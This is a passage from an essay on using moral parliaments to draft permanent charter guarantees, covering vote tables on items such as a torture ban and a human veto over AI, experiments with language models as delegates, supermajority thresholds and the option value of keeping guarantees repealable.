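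Helen Frowe argues that people must almost always choose the lesser evil. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer try to refute her main argument and defend the more common view that choosing the lesser evil is usually optional. If Frowe is right, rights-based delegates have much less reason to object to a duty to enforce the ban.

The planning algorithm in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) records whether each outcome violates a duty, instead of turning the duty into a large negative number. It also ranks moral theories in order of priority, with ties, instead of weighting them by credence. In the paper's example, Hal has lost his insulin and may die unless he takes some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. Utilitarianism counts the expected deaths, while deontology can treat the theft simply as a violation.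 This represents duties more faithfully than a score of −100 does. But if a parliament put rights-based ethics first in the order, the other 75 delegates would matter only when that theory was indifferent between the options.

### Human, person or sentient being

A drafter can change a result by rewording a guarantee, even if no one's moral views change. *Accounting for Context* discusses the well-known example of a rule against vehicles in a park. An ambulance is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule presumably didn't mean to keep it from an injured person. In another of the paper's examples, a robot ordered never to let a human come to harm stops someone from performing an emergency tracheostomy. A permanent guarantee would face many more unforeseen cases, including some involving new kinds of beings.

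The table compares wordings of three charter items. The scores for the original wordings come from the worked vote, and the others are invented.

| Wording | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Rights-based | Person-affecting | Perfectionist | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material minimum for every human (original) | +1 | +2 | +5 | +8 | −1 | 90 |
| Material minimum for every person, including AIs that can reason | +3 | +2 | +7 | −2 | −3 | 70 |
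| Material minimum for every sentient being | −2 | +4 | −1 | −6 | −5 | 15 |
| Protection for sentient AIs (original) | +6 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 45 |
| Protection for AIs that are persons | +3 | +3 | +5 | −3 | −1 | 70 |
| Human veto over AI (original) | −2 | −1 | +3 | +8 | −3 | 45 |
| Human oversight of AI | +1 | +1 | +4 | +5 | −1 | 90 |

A material minimum for every sentient being loses most of its support because digital minds may be easy to copy. Anyone could then create a billion of them, each with a permanent claim on everyone else's resources. Replacing "sentient being" with "person" partly avoids this problem but introduces an ambiguity, since the law in many countries already treats companies as persons.

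Changing "sentient AIs" to "AIs that are persons" wins over the rights-based delegates for the same reason that the Kantian correction does. It also leaves out AIs that can suffer but can't reason, so the total utilitarian and suffering-focused scores fall. Seventy delegates would vote for the narrower protection, but it wouldn't cover some of the beings that its strongest supporters most wanted to help.

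"Oversight" here means a right to inspect AI systems and challenge their decisions, but not to block them. It passes easily because it gives humans some protection without letting them overrule everyone else. But it also gives person-affecting delegates less reason to trade, because they get 5 points from oversight alone, the same as from the original deal combining the veto with AI protection. Replacing "veto" with "oversight" could therefore leave sentient AIs without protection.

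If people later interpret oversight to include the power to shut an AI down, the parliament will have adopted something close to the veto that 55 delegates opposed. The British government's phrase "retain control" can be read as including that power or not.

### Who chooses the theories and the options

Someone also has to decide which theories get seats. The table shows the results of removing one theory at a time from the original parliament while leaving the other delegates as they are.

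| Theory removed | Vote on AI protection | Vote on the human veto | Items adopted by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 15 to 55 | 45 to 25 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Suffering-focused ethics | 30 to 55 | 45 to 40 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Rights-based ethics | 45 to 30 | 20 to 55 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Person-affecting ethics | 45 to 35 | 25 to 55 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Perfectionism | 45 to 45 | 45 to 45 | 1, 2, 3 |

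Leaving out any of the four largest theories makes one of the two AI items permanent, and leaving out perfectionism produces two ties. Adding a theory can matter as much. Virtue ethics, for example, has no seats in this parliament. If it were added with 11 delegates who liked both AI items, both would pass.

Splitting a theory into versions that agree doesn't change a majority vote, but versions of rights-based ethics may disagree about AI. If 6 of the 25 rights-based delegates represent a version that covers rational AIs, item 4 gets 51 votes. Under My Favourite Theory, splitting can matter even when the versions agree. If total utilitarianism's 30 seats are divided equally between two versions, rights-based ethics becomes the largest theory, and the charter contains the human veto instead of AI protection.

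The list of options can matter just as much. If an agenda setter removes AI protection and the settlement limit from the charter, leaving items 1, 2, 3 and 5, the human veto fails with variances equalised. It scores −0.08, compared with +0.13 when all six items are on the agenda. Total utilitarians care most about the two missing items, so without them, rescaling magnifies their scores for everything else, including their opposition to the veto. Without rescaling, the veto would pass under expected choiceworthiness in both cases.

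Duplicate options can change the result of a Borda vote. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which someone can divert a trolley, push a man in front of it or do nothing. Diverting it wins, but doing nothing wins if the switch can move left or right and each direction counts as a separate option.

The charter has the same weakness. In the original Borda vote, items 1 to 5 beat items 1 to 4 by 70 points. An agenda setter could reverse this by adding three trivially reworded copies of the package of items 1, 2 and 4. Total utilitarians rank that package between the two leaders, so each copy gives items 1 to 4 another 30 points relative to items 1 to 5. With three copies, items 1 to 4 win by 20 points and the charter loses the human veto.

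MacAskill and colleagues address this by giving every option a size, which its duplicates split between them. This works for obvious copies and for variance. But someone must judge when two drafts are the same option, and changing a single word can matter a lot, as with "veto" and "oversight".

### Overruling a unanimous preference

Under the weak Pareto principle, if every theory ranks one option above another, the parliament should too. Expected choiceworthiness satisfies this principle when the credences are the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil prove in *Accounting for Context* that it can violate the principle when the credences vary between options to reflect the context.

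Their example is a variant of the firefighting robot's choice between the insulin and the patient. The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, which calls for following rules in familiar cases and calculating consequences in others. The insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under act utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under two-level utilitarianism, so the insulin scores higher under both.

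The robot has too little computing power to trust its calculations. Both theories rely on calculation to judge the insulin, so their credences for that option do not change. For the patient, two-level utilitarianism can rely on a simple rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to about 87%. The insulin's total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the patient's is about 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though both theories rank the insulin higher.

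Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall. The overall rate was lower because women more often applied to departments that admitted few applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that methods that ignore context have serious limitations.

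Their conclusion is harder to accept for a charter. Every theory favours the torture ban (item 1), so every theory prefers the package of items 1, 2 and 3 to the package of items 2 and 3 alone. With the original credences, the larger package wins by 13.4 to 8.0. Suppose someone raises the person-affecting credence to 64% when evaluating only the smaller package, perhaps because its effects on living people are easier to predict. The smaller package then wins by 13.5 to 13.4, and the parliament rejects a torture ban that all 100 delegates want. Using the same credences for every package avoids this, and the delegates can still lower the scores of any guarantee whose effects they can't predict.

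## Experiments with language models as delegates

A score table reduces each moral theory to a few numbers, and whoever fills it in has to guess how the theory's supporters would judge every item. The alternative is to have language models argue for the theories, debate the items and vote. Unlike a table, a model can give reasons, answer objections and suggest new wording. But several experiments suggest that models often drift away from the theories they are supposed to represent.

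### Automated Parliaments

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) turns Newberry and Ord's thought experiment into a software design. Each delegate consists of three models. A generator answers a moral question from the standpoint of one theory, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the theory. Training rewards a modifier for producing the answer with the highest overall score, but only if that answer also fits its own theory well enough, so that it can't earn the reward with an answer that suits only the other delegates' theories.

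In their illustration, 20 people on a desert island must share limited food. The deontologist wants equal shares, the utilitarian wants to give more to the most productive, and the virtue ethicist wants to help those in need. After two rounds of editing, one answer was to give everyone a portion, put those in need first, and use the rest to reward productive work. Nobody had listed this option in advance, so a vote on fixed options could not have produced it.

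The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting decides the outcome, but the software picks the answer with the highest credence-weighted score. This maximizes expected choiceworthiness with every theory's scores confined to the same scale, so it reintroduces the comparisons between theories that a parliament was meant to avoid.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators, with no editing, debate or voting. They showed three chatbots (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 answers that people had scored under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then asked them to score another 20. The squared errors were 35%, 72% and 64% lower than when the same chatbots gave each answer a single score for all three theories. That comparison was bound to favour the parliament, because one number can't match three different human scores. The chatbots giving single scores also hadn't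 seen the 40 examples.

### Two panels on ventilators

A later system, ADEPT, did hold debates. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) imagined an English region with 32 ventilators that expects 58 patients to need one within 72 hours. OpenAI's o3 model played all six members of an ethics panel, who made opening statements, replied to each other and voted by secret ballot on four rules. For a second debate, Zohny replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal adviser.

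| Rule | Votes on the first panel | Votes on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Best prognosis first, with ventilators reassigned if a patient gets worse | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
| Best prognosis first, with a weighted lottery to break ties | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal adviser |
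| Best prognosis first, with no reassignment | None | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
| Extra points for essential workers | None | None |

Both panels chose the rule with the lottery by four votes to two. That rule ranks patients by prognosis and draws lots only when they tie for the last ventilator. But three of the four members who sat on both panels changed their votes.

In the first debate, the consequentialist estimated that reassigning ventilators would save six to nine more people than leaving them in place. In the second, after hearing the legal adviser, it also counted the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and traumatised staff, and switched to the lottery. A table of fixed scores can't represent this effect of a legal argument on a consequentialist's estimates. If the new estimate is better, the consequentialist should change its vote. But the model gave no data for the added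 harms, and Zohny thinks its reasoning looks "adaptively convenient".

Each panel met only once, and the model's answers vary from run to run, so a second run with the same members might have changed some votes. Zohny accepts that two debates are too few to show how consistent the results are, and that o3 may simply lean towards options that sound fair. The care ethicist also cited inaccurate references. Such errors would be harder to catch in a debate about the next million years, because there is much less evidence to check against.

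### How discussion changes votes

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues ran a far larger experiment, in which five models from different developers debated 1,000 dilemmas. The dilemmas followed the Moral Machine, an online study that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models voted privately and then debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before debating and on 94.7% by the end. A model's odds of switching were about 27 times higher if it started in the minority.

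The debates also moved the models away from human preferences. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the average gap was 0.209 for the initial votes and 0.315 for the collective decisions. The gap grew most on whether to spare humans or animals, where the models began very close to the human average and ended up sparing humans almost every time. Todorov and colleagues don't claim that the decisions became morally worse, and the human answers, like the models' initial votes, were given without debate. How easily minorities gave in is more worrying for a moral parliament than the shift away from human preferences.

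Those models were speaking for themselves, so changing their minds was at least reasonable, but a delegate for a theory has less reason to do so. A perfectionist delegate might vote for legal protection for sentient AIs in return for something else, but 90 other delegates' disagreement with perfectionism is no evidence about what perfectionism implies.

Discussion may also favour some theories over others. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. Each model answered both alone and after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. Discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80% in dilemmas about direct personal harm, such as pushing one person to save five, but made no significant difference in dilemmas about indirect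 harm, such as flipping a switch. All six models became more approving in groups, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

Human groups shift in the same direction, and earlier research suggests that this is because they pay more attention to consequences. The reasons seem to vary among the models. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which utilitarianism opposes. Keshmirian and colleagues didn't assign theories to the models, and they told the groups to work towards a shared judgment, so delegates told to defend a theory might resist the shift better. If they didn't, the rights-based delegates would probably concede the most, for example on searching innocent people's computers to enforce the torture ban.

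Facts can disappear along with disagreement. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave each model in a group different facts about an issue and checked which ones still appeared after three rounds of discussion. They used 710 everyday moral conflicts and 1,044 issues from the news. Groups of GPT-4.1 lost up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to the issue, while groups of Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%. These figures probably overstate the damage, because a fact counts as lost if nobody repeats it in the last round, even if it influenced the discussion. But only the final text of a permanent guarantee binds people, so a condition that a delegate wins in the first round, such as allowing searches only when there is evidence, has no effect if the final draft leaves it out.

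### A different model for each view

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) uses the term "artificial consensus" for models converging on the same option regardless of the values assigned to them. One likely cause is that a single model usually plays every role. Sela tested this with the AI Council, a system in which three models argue for three policies and seven evaluators then rank the policies without seeing each other's answers. Each evaluator is assigned a value, such as security, efficiency or simplicity.

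The experiment had 120 deliberations, half on child welfare and half on housing. In 25 of the runs on each topic, a single model played every role, and in the other 35, each evaluator was a different model. Sela measured first-choice concentration, which is 100% if all seven evaluators prefer the same policy and 14% if each prefers a different one. The bloc sizes in the table are calculated from these percentages.

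| Topic and models | First-choice concentration | Average size of the largest bloc | Winning policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare, one model | 70.9% | 5.6 of 7 | Intensive family support in all 25 runs |
| Child welfare, different models | 46.1% | 4.5 of 7 | Intensive family support in 32 of 35 |
| Housing, one model | 46.0% | 4.5 of 7 | Public housing in 23 of 25 |
| Housing, different models | 22.9% | 3.4 of 7 | Rent control in 15 of 35, public housing in 12 |

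Using different models clearly produced more disagreement, but the assigned values may not have caused it. Three of the seven evaluators were assigned the same value, security, and still behaved differently. One of them, a Gemma model, consistently favoured established methods, while a Qwen model often drifted into arguments about performance. Each model also kept the same role throughout, so the effect of the role can't be separated from the effect of the model. In a parliament with this design, the delegate for perfectionism could vote unusually because of the model playing it rather than because of perfectionism itself.

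Sela tried to measure faithfulness by having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value, without showing it the votes. Among pairs of values that ought to conflict, both sides reasoned faithfully only about half the time (55% for child welfare and 45% for housing). When Sela weighted the votes by these scores, concentration fell from 46.1% to 40.8% on child welfare but rose from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing, where the most faithful evaluators happened to agree.

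A moral parliament shouldn't use such weights. They would reduce a theory's influence because a weak model was representing it, even though nobody's credence in the theory had changed. Replacing the model or running the debate again would be better.

The evaluators in the AI Council were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in earlier versions of the system they either ignored a counterargument or gave in completely. Larger models may be able to consider an objection and reject it. But Wan and colleagues found that much more capable models also converged, and that their final positions stayed close to the views they held without any assigned role.

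### Can language models make deals?

There seems to be no published experiment in which delegates for moral theories trade votes. The closest is a bargaining game in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). A Qwen model played three representatives, each told to get as many points as possible for its own group. One representative requested a plan, and another chose the one plan that would go to a vote. Unless all three approved it, every group received a fallback payoff.

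| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another available plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requester voted no and everyone got the fallback, although two of the plans would have made all three groups better off. This happened repeatedly. In all 60 games, the requester asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but only 6 games ended with one. A proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan about half the time. When the proposer could see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number of games that ended with such a plan rose to 31.

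The representatives voted sensibly, approving every offer that helped all three groups, and the requester rejected every offer that would have lowered its own group's score. The failure was in deciding what to offer. In separate games, Ali had GPT-4.1 play under two voting rules. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, each of which left one group worse off, while only two passed under unanimity, both of which helped everyone.

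Language-model delegates could fail in the same way over the two AI items in the charter. Most would gain if both passed, but somebody has to propose the deal. Showing the delegates who would gain from each package should help, though the software would then do part of the bargaining for them.

Research on commercial bargaining also suggests that models reach agreements more readily than they reach good ones. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a set of 160 negotiation tasks, counts a deal as efficient if it leaves almost no joint gains unclaimed. Claude reached such deals 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. Only about 8% of either model's deals were also fair, judged by their Nash product.

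Training may help delegates trade votes. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an equivalent of vote trading in a game where two players divide three books, a hat and two balls. The trained model gets points for the books but none for the hat, which is worth the most to its partner, so both gain if the model takes the books and its partner takes the hat. Moral trades are harder because nobody tells the delegates how many points each outcome is worth.

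### A test on the six charter items

An experiment on the charter should test whether the models can bargain separately from whether they can work out what their theories imply, since existing studies tend to mix the two. In half of the debates, the delegates would receive the scores from the worked vote. In the other half, they would receive only a description of their theory and would score the items themselves.

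The hand-worked result is the benchmark. Delegates who use the original scores and vote on each item separately should adopt items 1 to 3. If they can make binding vote trades, they should be able to adopt items 1 to 5. When the delegates produce their own scores, a program can calculate both results from those scores. Any difference between the calculated results and what the delegates adopt must then come from the debate or the bargaining.

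The credence in each theory would stay the same as in the original parliament. One model could control all of a theory's votes and divide them between packages. Running a hundred separate models would cost more without adding independent votes, since many would be copies of one another.

Five models from different developers would rotate through the theories, so that each plays every theory once. That makes five parliaments, and repeating each one 20 times gives 100 debates for every version of the test. If a package wins about half of them, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, assuming the runs are independent. Another 100 debates, with one model playing every theory, would measure how much using a single model inflates consensus.

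Delegates need detailed descriptions of their theories. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a project on teaching ethics through group discussion, found that instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often led to vague answers. Zohny's descriptions are a better starting point because they include each theory's main principle, its criteria for decisions and the arguments its supporters would never use. Supporters of each theory should write its description without mentioning the six items, or the delegates would just repeat the writers' verdicts on them.

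Each debate could then run as follows:

1. The delegates privately score the six items in random order, because Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, in *LLM Voting*, found that the order of options affected how GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted.
2. They debate the items, and each delegate proposes at least one complete package. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), where the parties negotiate over five issues at once, a failed proposal likewise commits nobody to anything. Giving everyone a turn also prevents a single proposer from blocking a good deal, as happened in Ali's games.
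3. They can offer each other trades in private messages, like the candidates in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), an experiment on elections among language models. The researchers keep the messages and check whether the delegates keep their promises.
4. They vote, and then privately score the items again.

The delegates should aim for the best package under their own theory and get no reward for being on the winning side. *NomicLaw* (2025), an experiment in which models draft and vote on laws, gives ten points for a winning proposal. In a moral parliament, this reward would encourage delegates to abandon unpopular theories.

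Comparing the delegates' scores before and after the debate would help distinguish compromise from artificial consensus. A delegate that compromises votes for an item it dislikes, gets something in return and still dislikes the item afterwards. The permanent limit on space settlement is a good test because only the suffering-focused delegates support it. If their score for it falls during the debate, the researchers could repeat the run while hiding how the other delegates intend to vote. A similar fall would suggest that the arguments were responsible, while a smaller fall would suggest that the model was following the majority.

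The delegates' own scores would be most useful for the two AI items, where reversing the sign of one score can change the majority vote. If delegates for rights-based ethics regularly scored AI protection positively, regardless of which model played them, the −1 in the table would need a better justification.

Some runs should also let the delegates rewrite the items. They might settle on human oversight instead of a veto, or find another compromise that isn't among the 64 packages. People could then score the new wording under each theory. Such a compromise is useful even if the model that suggested it misrepresented its theory, because others can judge it for themselves.

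A version that needs less computation would ask one model to imagine the whole negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to identify everyone involved, list the possible actions and simulate the bargaining. If a single model produced the same packages and arguments as five separate delegates, there would be little reason to run the full debate.

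None of these comparisons can establish that a model represents a theory faithfully. Specialists could read the speeches without labels, identify the theory behind each one and mark any mistakes. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, would help with grading because it has criteria for whether an answer explains how it weighs competing considerations. But specialists disagree about what their theories imply, and a well-argued speech can still reach a conclusion that the model would have favoured under any theory. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), who built the policy debate system *KITA AI*, warn that the underlying models' biases remain even when the models play assigned roles. Their system reports unresolved disagreement as a finding, which would suit the charter test better than declaring a single winner.

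More runs would reduce the effect of chance but not of biases that all five models share. Such biases are a particular concern for the two AI items, since developers may train their models to talk about AI rights and human control in certain ways. To test for this, some debates could replace the AI systems in item 4 with another new kind of sentient being, such as animals with enhanced intelligence. If a delegate's score changed a lot and nothing in its theory explained the change, the model's training would be a likely cause.

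## Whether a parliamentary majority justifies permanence

Even if every delegate represented its theory perfectly, a vote in a moral parliament would reflect only people's credences at the time. A later parliament can repeal an ordinary law if credences change, but a permanent guarantee would stay in force even if nobody still believed the theories that had favoured it. A majority large enough to pass an ordinary law may therefore be too small to justify a permanent guarantee.

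### When permanence is worth the risk

Suppose a guarantee is worth g if it is right and −L if it is mistaken, and let q be the chance that it is mistaken. Making it permanent has an expected value of (1 − q)g − qL, which is positive only when

q < g / (g + L)

With invented values of g = 6 and L = 20, the limit is 6/26, or about 23%. L might be larger than g because ordinary laws could achieve much of what a good guarantee does, whereas a bad permanent guarantee also stops anyone from replacing it with something better.

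This limit implies a voting threshold. If one of the theories in the parliament is true, the share of votes against an item is the chance that the true theory opposes it. A permanent guarantee then needs at least L/(g + L) of the votes, or 77% in this example. A simple majority is enough only if the loss from a mistaken guarantee (L) is no larger than the gain from a correct one (g). The threshold should be two-thirds if the loss is twice the gain, and 90% if it is nine times the gain.

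In the original parliament, theories that oppose the material minimum have 10% of the credence and those that oppose the survival guarantee have 15%. Both items are under the 23% limit, as is the torture ban, which no theory opposes. The two AI items are far over it at 55%. The survival guarantee would also exceed the limit if it had a 10% chance of backfiring for a reason unrelated to ethics, such as a bad definition of "humanity", because its total chance of being mistaken would rise to 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 23.5%.

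This test doesn't account for how strongly each theory favors or opposes a guarantee. An alternative test keeps the original scores but gives losses extra weight because nobody can undo them. Under expected choiceworthiness, the human veto fails if losses count more than about 2.2 times as much as gains, and AI protection fails above 2.7 times. The survival guarantee passes until losses count about 11 times as much, and the material minimum passes until they count more than 34 times as much.

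A supporter of expected choiceworthiness could object that the scores already describe permanent guarantees, so the extra weight counts the same losses twice. That is a good objection if the only choice is between a permanent guarantee and none. But a parliament could also adopt a guarantee that later generations can repeal, which is the stronger reason for caution.

### Supermajorities

Many institutions require more than a simple majority for important decisions. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) gives three-fifths, two-thirds and three-quarters as possible definitions of consensus, and mentions that three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment to the US Constitution.

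If the original parliament requires unanimity for each item, only the torture ban passes. A 90% threshold adds the material minimum. AI protection and the human veto also pass at that threshold if the delegates vote on them as one package, which gets 90 votes to 10. A two-thirds threshold adds the survival guarantee, which has 85 votes.

The 90% charter would be strange because it would give humans a permanent veto over AI without guaranteeing that humans survive. Suffering-focused delegates have enough votes to block the survival guarantee on its own, but they would accept it as part of the AI package. They score the three items together at +3, and the perfectionists score them at 0.

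Putting several items to a single vote can defeat the purpose of even a unanimity rule. Items 1 to 5 together score above having no charter under all five theories, since the perfectionists want the torture ban and the survival guarantee enough to accept the rest. A single vote on the package could therefore make the human veto permanent by 100 votes to 0, although 55 delegates oppose it. Under a 90% rule, a permanent limit on space settlement could pass the same way. Requiring a separate supermajority for each item would prevent this, but it would also prevent the trade on the AI items that 90 delegates want.

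The next table applies several thresholds to the five parliaments with different credences, with a separate vote on each item.

| Parliament | Majority | Two-thirds | Three-quarters | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Effective altruists | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Rights-heavy | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Suffering-focused majority | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
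| Professional philosophers | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The human veto and the limit on space settlement fail in all five parliaments under a two-thirds rule, and AI protection also fails under a three-quarters rule. Only the torture ban passes every time at the higher thresholds.

A formal argument also supports raising the threshold when proposals tend to be bad. *The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient* (2018) models a society that votes on proposals with random gains and losses, and calculates which threshold makes the society richest. The best threshold is 50% if the average proposal is neutral and 61% if it causes a loss of half a standard deviation. The model does not address irreversibility, but it is relevant if most drafts of a permanent guarantee would contain serious mistakes.

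A high threshold can also block good guarantees. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a parliament with a majority party, a minority party and independents. Under a two-thirds rule, the majority needs the minority's support, and almost nothing passes if there are too many independents. Unanimity is even riskier, because any single delegate could veto even the torture ban. One remedy in *Measuring social consensus* is to allow a fixed number of dissenters, as in clubs that reportedly require two votes against a candidate to exclude them.

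### Keeping the power to repeal

The value of a right to repeal depends on who will use it. Let a be the chance that later generations repeal a guarantee that is right, and b the chance that they repeal one that is mistaken. If any repeal comes early, before the guarantee has done much good or harm, the repealable version is worth (1 − a)g if it is right and −(1 − b)L if it is mistaken. Permanence is better than repealability only when

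q < ag / (ag + bL)

The table uses g = 6 and L = 20 again, with invented chances of repeal.

| Later generations' judgment | Chance of repeal if right (a) | Chance of repeal if mistaken (b) | Permanence beats repealability if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/6 | 9/10 | 5% |
| No better than chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 23% |
| Poor | 2/3 | 3/10 | 40% |

If later generations have good judgment, only the torture ban should be permanent. The material minimum and the survival guarantee are worth adopting, but they are worth more if they can be repealed. Even the AI items become worth adopting if they can be repealed. Each has a 55% chance of being mistaken, so its expected value is 0.45 × 5 − 0.55 × 2 = +1.15 if it is repealable and −8.3 if it is permanent.

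Economists use "option value" to mean the benefit of being able to choose later. According to *Option value, an introductory guide*, it depends on three conditions: future costs and benefits are uncertain, people can learn more over time, and they can delay the decision. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two well-known treatments of the idea. Arrow and Fisher argued in 1974 that keeping the ability to act differently has positive value while new information is still arriving. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, which uses the option up. On their account, the expected benefits of committing must exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

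MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. In his essay for Forethought, he suggests a term of 20 years, or one that ends after computers have done a certain amount of work. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It operated under interim agreements for about nine years before the definitive ones took effect. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

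MacAskill finds temporary commitments especially compelling for AI rights and the use of space (items 4 and 6), because nobody yet knows enough to decide these issues well.

But repeated renewal also risks losing a good guarantee by accident. If a guarantee faces a 1% chance of defeat at a renewal vote every 20 years, it has only about a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years. How much this matters depends on what people could repair afterwards. A later parliament could bring back the material minimum, but if the survival guarantee lapsed at the wrong moment, there might be no humans left to restore it.

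Rejecting a permanent guarantee doesn't always keep options open. In space settlement, for example, a permanent limit would rule out most possible futures, but having no limit could also be irreversible, since it might be impossible to recall settlers who had left the solar system. A temporary limit would avoid both problems. MacAskill also suggests restrictions that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. Total utilitarians score a permanent limit at −10, but they might accept waiting a century if it made good settlement more likely.

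The main objection to option value is that later decision-makers may be worse than present ones. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who make this point about leaving the decision on space settlement to future agents. They expect most future harm to occur in futures that indifferent or malicious agents control. Such agents would decide worse than people could now, so leaving the choice to them is worth little. This is a strong argument for making the torture ban permanent, because a cruel government is the kind that would repeal it. The argument is much weaker for the AI items, where well-meaning people could easily discover that today's majority was wrong.

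A right to repeal also needs protection from anyone who wants to abolish it. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", in which society has to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself cause the lock-in. In his later essay *Viatopia*, written for Forethought, MacAskill calls for both open options and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the institutions protecting them. A charter could provide some of both by making the repeal procedure harder to change than the guarantees. This is still a permanent commitment, but people would have to be right about a procedure rather than about the moral status of every future being.

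### Deals that have to come early

Waiting can also rule out agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit, just as homeowners can insure against lightning only before it strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to the United States and China. Suppose each has a 50% chance of using advanced AI to dominate the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about proportional changes in its resources, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). Under an agreement to share equally, each would get 5,000.

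The agreement becomes harder to reach as it becomes clearer who will win. A country with more than about a 92% chance of winning would refuse an equal split, and one with a 99% chance would insist on at least 91% of the resources. Forethought's shorter article, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, concludes that deals made while no party knows the outcome tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. A reader replied that powerful parties often break their promises once they no longer need the other side. The deal would therefore need to be enforced as well as made early.

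Of the charter items, the material minimum fits this argument best. Before AGI, few people can be sure whether they will own valuable machines or depend on those who do, so most have reason to want insurance. After AGI, the owners may see no reason to pay for it. The human veto fits the argument poorly, because humans would write the rule while they still held power over AI systems that had no part in the agreement.

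The argument is also weaker for moral theories than for countries. If China loses the race, its people still have a claim to a decent share of the world's resources, but perfectionist delegates have no similar claim to keep their influence if later inquiry shows that perfectionism is false. Today's delegates might all prefer a permanent compromise to the risk of losing everything when people learn more, but the compromise would also preserve the influence of false theories despite the evidence against them.

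One way around this is to make an agreement depend on what people learn. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava would care much more about having resources if there were objective moral facts, while Ben's motivation doesn't depend on this. They agree that Ben will pay Ava if a trusted arbiter, perhaps an AI system, concludes that such facts exist, and that Ava will pay Ben if it concludes that they don't. A charter could similarly end the human veto if an agreed procedure established that AI systems' interests counted as much as humans'. Agreeing on that procedure might be as hard for the delegates as agreeing on the veto.

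Forethought worries that people will make early deals before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave all citizens equal vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most people were short of money and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, and letting courts cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

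Another safeguard is to agree in stages. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But the stronger side at the review can demand better terms, and both sides may race to become stronger before it. Forethought still favours allowing some early deals, especially agreements between great powers to share resources.

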